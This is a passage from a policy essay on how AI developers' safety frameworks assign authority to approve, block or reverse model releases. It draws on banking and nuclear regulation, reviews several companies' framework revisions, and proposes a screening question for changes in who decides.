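OSHA's approach is less burdensome than the nuclear ones because the employer does the review and doesn't need the agency's permission. It is also more fragile, because an employer can argue that the memorandum stretches a rule that doesn't mention organisation, and a later administration could interpret the same words more narrowly. AI companies that rely on a general phrase such as "material modification" to cover changes to who decides would have the same problem.

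### One accountable person

British banking regulators make sure everyone knows which executive is responsible for what. After the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The main response was the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016.

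Under the regime, a bank needs regulatory approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. Each of these managers has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how responsibilities and reporting lines fit together. If a manager's responsibilities change significantly, the bank must send the regulators a revised statement and update the map. In 2025 the regulators proposed letting firms submit updated statements less often, to reduce paperwork.

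A bank can therefore move a responsibility between two executives who already hold approved posts without asking permission, as long as it records and reports the move. It needs consent if the move puts someone into a new senior function. This requirement is lighter than the nuclear rules, but it would have made several changes at AI developers easier to see. A company couldn't have replaced "the Preparedness team" with unnamed staff without telling outsiders who was now in charge of the evidence.

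The regime also supports an argument for allowing some shifts in authority. If a committee of six approves a release that goes badly, each member can say that the others seemed satisfied. A single officer cannot share the blame this way, and so has more reason to read the test results closely. A single officer can also decide faster, and employees know whom to warn. On this view, replacing two approvers with one may make the framework safer, and a screening question that treats the change as suspicious is mistaken.

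This argument has some merit, because a second signature can make each reviewer less careful, as the formal models showed. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed thought it had improved behaviour, although firms are not neutral judges of their own conduct.

But accountability mostly works after the event. The bank TSB locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved to a new computer system in April 2018. Five years later, the regulator fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee the outsourcing involved. The regulator could hold him to account because his responsibilities were clear, and the penalty may well have made other executives more careful, but it couldn't undo the failure. The harm from a catastrophe caused by an AI model could far exceed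 any penalty a person can pay, so the threat of punishment would reflect only a tiny part of that harm.

A single decision-maker is also easier to pressure. A head of safety may find it harder to refuse the chief executive alone than together with a colleague. And being accountable doesn't help someone notice a mistake that only a person with different training would catch.

More fundamentally, the argument confuses who answers for a decision with how many people must agree to it. The British regime deals with who answers. It leaves boards and credit committees in place, and the regulators say that individual accountability exists alongside the board's collective responsibility. Where two managers share a responsibility, the regulators normally hold each of them accountable for all of it, so neither can use the sharing as an excuse. The case for accountability is a good reason to make one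 named officer answer for every release. But a developer could do that and still require a second person's consent, so it is a poor reason to remove that requirement.

It does count against the invented revision. If the safety officer can only be consulted, the company can't fairly hold that officer responsible for a release that the head of product approved. Yet readers may still assume that the "chief safety officer" is in charge of safety. With a statement of responsibilities, the company would at least have to say which of the two now answers for the decision.

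### What the AI rules require

AI developers are not subject to any equivalent of the NRC's prior approval. The American state laws and the EU's code of practice rely on disclosure, and they differ in how much a developer must disclose about who decides.

California's SB 53 requires only a general description of governance, so a developer doesn't have to disclose who approves a release. Developers must publish and justify material modifications to their frameworks, which could reasonably include removing a safety officer's veto, but nobody outside the company has to agree to the change.

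The law also gives developers a reason to be vague about who decides. They must comply with their own published frameworks, and each violation can cost up to $1 million, but the law sets no minimum standard for how clearly a framework must identify the decision-maker. A company that writes "the chief safety officer approves every release" breaks its framework if someone else approves one. It would face much less risk if it wrote "appropriate leadership approves every release" instead.

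New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. That is narrower than naming who approves a release, but it would have given regulators someone to ask. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, which requires developers to describe their governance in general terms and to publish and justify material changes. New York developers will have to register with the state, but they won't need the state's consent to change who decides.

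Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to the other two, so what the public learns about who decides again depends largely on how a company describes its governance. Morrison Foerster identified one important difference in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026): SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit comes after the company has acted, so it doesn't amount to consent. But if the framework names an approver, an auditor could notice that someone else had taken over the role during the year.

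The EU's code goes furthest on the allocation of responsibility. In Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the organisation. The code separates four jobs: overseeing the company's risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The framework must describe how the company has allocated these jobs.

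The EU's AI Office sees the framework, while the public may get only a summary. This may help explain the governance section in Google's version 3.1, whose phrase about responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" closely follows the code's wording. Google may have given the AI Office a much fuller account.

When a signatory updates its framework, it notifies the AI Office and gives its reasons. The Office can ask questions or investigate whether the company is meeting its legal duties, but the company doesn't have to wait for an answer before the update takes effect.

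The invented revision could be made without breaking Commitment 8 of the code. The code accepts an arrangement in which heads of research or product own the risks that their work creates, while a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. A head of product who approves safeguards after consulting the safety officer fits that description quite well. The code protects the safety officer's independence but doesn't give the officer a veto, so a company that removes the veto can still have allocated every responsibility the code requires.

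## Wording a screening question about authority and trying it on real revisions

Under the AI rules governments have adopted so far, a developer can remove its safety officer's veto and explain the change afterwards. A developer that wants to examine such a change before it takes effect has to screen its own revisions.

Published proposals for handling revisions mostly concern disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that without change logs and reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened promise. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework went further by requiring a team that proposed a change to the framework to summarise the evidence against it as well as for it. Version 2 has no such requirement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists recent changes to the company's policy under five headings, with changes in governance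 and review separate from changes in thresholds. Those changes had already taken effect, but the list shows that a developer can easily report the two kinds separately.

A screening question would also fit naturally into existing frameworks, since by METR's count all twelve cover how the company updates them, while only nine contain capability thresholds. METR (2025) has written an example framework for a hypothetical developer and released it into the public domain, so anyone could add a question to it.

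### The question and its verbs

The following question is a new proposal, which no developer or regulator has adopted:

> Does the revision change who may make, approve, block or reverse a decision about capabilities, safeguards or deployment, who may interpret or amend the framework, or the terms on which any of them act?

The terms are the items in the last column of the authority table, such as appointments and access to evidence, plus the timing of notice.

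A reviewer answers the screening question by comparing the old and new authority tables. "Nobody" and "we" count as entries, so if a revision replaces a named officer with "we", the answer is yes. The answer is also yes if the reviewer can't tell whether an entry has changed. The people who propose the revision shouldn't answer the question, which at Anthropic rules out the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

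Each verb covers a change the others could miss. "Make" covers a decision that moves from one person to another, or from a named person to nobody in particular. "Approve" covers a change to who must give a second signature. If a framework requires two officers to approve a release and a revision removes one, the other still decides, so a reviewer who asked only who makes the decision might see no change.

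The question must include "block" because some bodies, such as OpenAI's SSC, can halt a release even though no release needs their consent. "Reverse" is there because reversing a decision is the only power over it that version 2 of OpenAI's framework gives the board. That power matters most when the company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it.

The question includes "interpret" because an interpretation can determine whether anyone else takes part in a decision. For example, Anthropic's RSO probably decides whether an argument about marginal risk played a "major role", and therefore whether the board and the LTBT must approve. The question includes "amend" because whoever can amend the framework can take away all the other rights.

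The question leaves out the rights to propose, advise and be informed. Large companies consult many people about a release, and a question that covered all of them would flag almost any edit to the procedure. But if a director has the right to block or reverse a decision, late notice can make that right useless. The question therefore covers notice and evidence only for people who hold one of the listed rights.

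### Which way the change points

If the answer is yes, the people proposing the revision would supply both tables, give their reasons and answer four follow-up questions.

| Follow-up question | Example of stronger oversight | Example of weaker oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decider more or less independent of commercial targets? | A safety board takes over from the head of product | The head of product gains the power to dismiss the safety officer |
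| Does the decider get more or less evidence, and sooner or later? | Directors get the full test results before a release | Directors get a summary after a release |
| Must more or fewer people consent? | An outside expert must also approve | Either of two officers may approve, where both had to before |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The release waits | The release goes ahead |

The formal models showed that stronger oversight isn't always better. So after the follow-up questions establish whether a change strengthens or weakens oversight, the fuller review still has to assess whether the change is worthwhile.

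The same revision can also increase the board's role in some decisions and reduce it in others. If a revision gives the board a veto over some releases but has the company notify the board later about others, the reviewer should report both changes and not try to work out a net effect, because the company could have made the first change without the second.

### Four revisions

The table below compares the proposed question with three questions about substance: whether a revision raises a threshold, weakens a required safeguard or drops a category of risk.

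| Revision | Flagged on substance? | Change in who holds a right? | Change in terms? | Direction for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Anthropic 3.2 | No | No | Yes | Stronger |
| OpenAI version 2 | Yes | Yes, over interpretation | Yes | Mostly weaker for the board |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Probably not | Yes | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Anthropic's version 3.0 would have gone to full review even if the screening had no question about authority. It dropped the promise about risk from the company's own models, removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the risk categories, and turned a security standard meant to stop governments from stealing model weights into a recommendation for the whole industry.

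But a reviewer busy with changes like these can miss the others. Williams and Freund read the policy closely, tracing an escape clause through the footnotes of earlier versions. Yet none of the six changes in their section on version 3.0 is about who decides. Elsewhere they describe the new approval role of the board and the LTBT, but they don't mention that Anthropic now only has to notify both bodies after the executives have approved a report. Their blog post wasn't meant to list every edit, but a reviewer answering the authority question would have needed to compare the old and new rules on notice.

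Version 3.2 is the only one of the four that clearly passes all three questions about substance. It also passes the first part of the authority question, because nobody gained or lost a right over a decision about a model. The answer to the authority question is yes only because the terms changed. The LTBT, which must approve some Risk Reports, gained better evidence and more control over outside reviews, including the choice of reviewers.

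All of this strengthens oversight. One reason to answer yes to the screening question anyway is that the person screening the revision shouldn't have to judge whether it is an improvement. The people who wrote the revision will nearly always think it is, which is why British nuclear regulators grade a reorganisation by what could go wrong.

Another reason is that even a good change can leave gaps. Version 3.2 doesn't specify what happens if the LTBT rejects every reviewer that Anthropic suggests. The policy requires some outside reviews, and a disagreement could delay them. A fuller review of the change might have led Anthropic to add a deadline or a way to settle the dispute. It would also have left a record of the LTBT's new rights that could help a later reviewer notice if Anthropic took them away.

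OpenAI's version 2 also needed a full review on substance because it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of risk and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. A reviewer who then asked only who makes the final decision would have found that it was still the chief executive. The only clear change in authority was over interpretation, where the SAG gained the final say on whether the framework covers a model.

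The more important changes were in the terms. The chief executive no longer had to consult the board about appointments to the SAG. The board no longer received documents automatically, and it lost its explicit right to request an audit. Under the beta, independent outsiders would audit the capability tests on a schedule set by the SAG, or when the board or the chief executive asked. Under version 2, OpenAI arranges outside testing if it decides that a release warrants testing and a suitable tester is available.

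Google DeepMind's version 3.1 would probably have passed the questions about substance. It added lower thresholds, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also describes its security standard as tougher. It merged the misalignment and AI research risk domains, so a careful reviewer might have checked whether the merger had dropped anything. The answer to the authority question is clearly yes, because more models now need the governance function's approval before release, and that function can waive the full capability assessment for a small model.

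The follow-up questions about independence and evidence can't be answered, because the framework doesn't identify the governance function. Readers can easily overlook this. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, summarises the framework as requiring approval from a "designated" body, although the framework designates none. The function may be the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which "approves model releases" according to an update on Google's responsible AI work (Google, 2026). If so, Google could say this in the framework in one sentence. If not, a release may need two approvals, and outsiders know nothing about one of the approvers.

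These trials are easier than real use because the question was worded after the revisions were made. They show that the question can help find changes to who decides, but not that a hurried reviewer using it would find them.

### Are questions about substance enough?

The four trials partly support the objection that a separate question is redundant. Two of the revisions would have gone to full review anyway. The other two mostly added oversight, apart from Google DeepMind's new waiver. The question is most needed for revisions that weaken someone's authority without changing the substance, and none of the four did that.

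The closest real example is Anthropic's version 3.1, which apparently ended the separate internal review of Risk Reports. But those reviewers only gave advice, and the revision also reworded a threshold, so it isn't a pure case either.

The question is still useful when a revision needs full review for other reasons, because reviewers tend to miss what they aren't looking for. Williams and Freund's list suggests this is a problem even for specialists. A developer could also change only who decides at any time, most easily in a small revision, and Anthropic made four revisions between April and July 2026.

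More precise thresholds would leave less to judgement and make it matter less who decides, so a better version of the objection is that developers should spend the effort there. But the frameworks are still far from that precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. In 2026, xAI made its framework less precise by replacing its numerical limits with overall judgement. While the frameworks leave this much open, whoever decides will keep setting the acceptable level of risk.

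### False alarms

The question might also flag every new job title, and reviewers might then start answering it without reading. The nuclear industry made a similar complaint about a rule it had to follow, and the NRC responded by exempting reorganisations that leave the checkers' authority and independence intact.

Anthropic's record gives a rough idea of how much work the question would create. The company revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Judging by the changelogs and the comparisons of the texts, the answer would have been yes for versions 2.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and no for versions 2.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 3.4. Even if each of the four resulting reviews took two people a full week, the total would be eight person-weeks over almost three years. The count of four could be too low, because changelogs sometimes leave out changes in authority.

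The answer for version 3.4 is no, even though fewer employees now see the full Risk Report. Those employees can object to redactions, but they hold none of the listed rights. Widening the question to include them would catch this change, along with many trivial changes in internal communication. The narrower wording seems better, even though it misses this change.

The answer is also no for routine appointments, because the question is about the rights attached to a post, not who holds it. For example, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, but this was not an authority shift because the committee's rights stayed the same.

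An appointment may still affect decisions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that he didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Someone with that view might vote to halt a release that another member would allow. Appointments can therefore matter more than many edits to a framework, but a company needs to examine them when it chooses the person, not through a question about revisions to a document.

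The burden could be heavier at a company whose framework names many posts. If most of the yes answers over a couple of years concern renamed committees, the company should add an exemption for new titles with identical duties. It should be much more reluctant to exempt changes in reporting lines, because these can take away an officer's independence without changing the officer's title or duties.

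### Authority on paper

Some critics doubt that the text of a framework constrains a company at all. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that version 2 doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will carry out any practice for reducing risk. If so, asking who holds which right under the framework may be a waste of time.

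If a revision gave the SAG a veto, for example, OpenAI would formally have a second approver, but the chief executive appoints the group's members and could replace them within a year. The events of November 2023 also support the critics, because the board used its right to dismiss the chief executive and he soon returned.

This is a good reason to ask about appointments, which the proposed question does through the terms. A reviewer can also count two approvers as one if either can replace the other at will. Under this rule, a veto for the SAG would not add an independent approver. Letting the board appoint the SAG would make a difference, even if the group still only advised. The rule is a little harsh, because an officer who depends on the chief executive can still object in writing or resign publicly.

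Formal rights are also useful because other people can insist on them, as two state attorneys general can with the SSC's power to halt a release. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses a similar problem inside the company. Staff can normally report violations to the RSO, but if a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Without that rule, the RSO, who interprets the policy, could be the only person to receive a report about their own violation.

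The critics are right that a text can't show whether anyone uses these rights, so someone has to look at actual decisions to find out. Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

### Changes that leave the text alone

The most serious weakness of the screening question is that people ask it only when somebody proposes a revision. OpenAI's reported reorganisation of its Preparedness team in July 2026 involved no new text, so it would not have prompted the question. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI first publicly named the executive in charge of this work when it disputed the report, so outsiders learned who managed the people producing the evidence only because of a news story.

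A periodic check of the authority table could catch many of these changes. Someone who doesn't work for the deciders would fill in the table from the framework. They would then use internal documents and interviews to find out who holds each right today, and look at a few recent decisions to see who made them, when, and with what evidence. Any difference between the framework and practice would get the same fuller review as a revision.

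| Change with no revised text | Would the check find it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI divides the Preparedness team's work among senior staff | Yes, if the table includes who writes the reports |
| The SSC gains the power to halt releases through agreements with two states | Yes, if the checker reads agreements outside the framework |
| Google asks a different council to judge safety cases | Only with access to internal records |
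| A safety officer also takes charge of product launches | Yes, if the checker asks about other duties |
| An approver starts signing without reading the reports | Perhaps, from a sample of recent decisions |

Anthropic could add such a check to the third-party review it already commissions about once a year, which covers whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer would need instructions to fill in the blanks as well as check compliance, because nobody can violate a rule worded only as "we determine". Other companies may have to create a review process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve frameworks 0% for involving internal auditors.

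An annual check would often come too late. If reorganisations happen at random times, the average wait for the next check is six months. OpenAI made its main decisions about Astra within about five weeks of the reported change at the end of July. The company would have needed to examine the reorganisation before it took effect.

Developers should therefore ask the screening question about revisions and about any reorganisation that affects a post or body in the authority table. Anthropic's table for version 3.0 has few entries besides the CEO, the RSO, the board, the LTBT and the people who write and review the reports, so most reorganisations wouldn't qualify. Changes to corporate documents would qualify if they affected who appoints the directors or the trustees. The periodic check would then be a backstop for changes nobody had reported.

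Neither the question nor the check would reveal pressure on a person whose decision rights stay the same. Thiokol reversed its advice on the night before the Challenger launch, but an authority table would have shown no change. A checker might have learned what happened by interviewing the engineers, but only after the launch.
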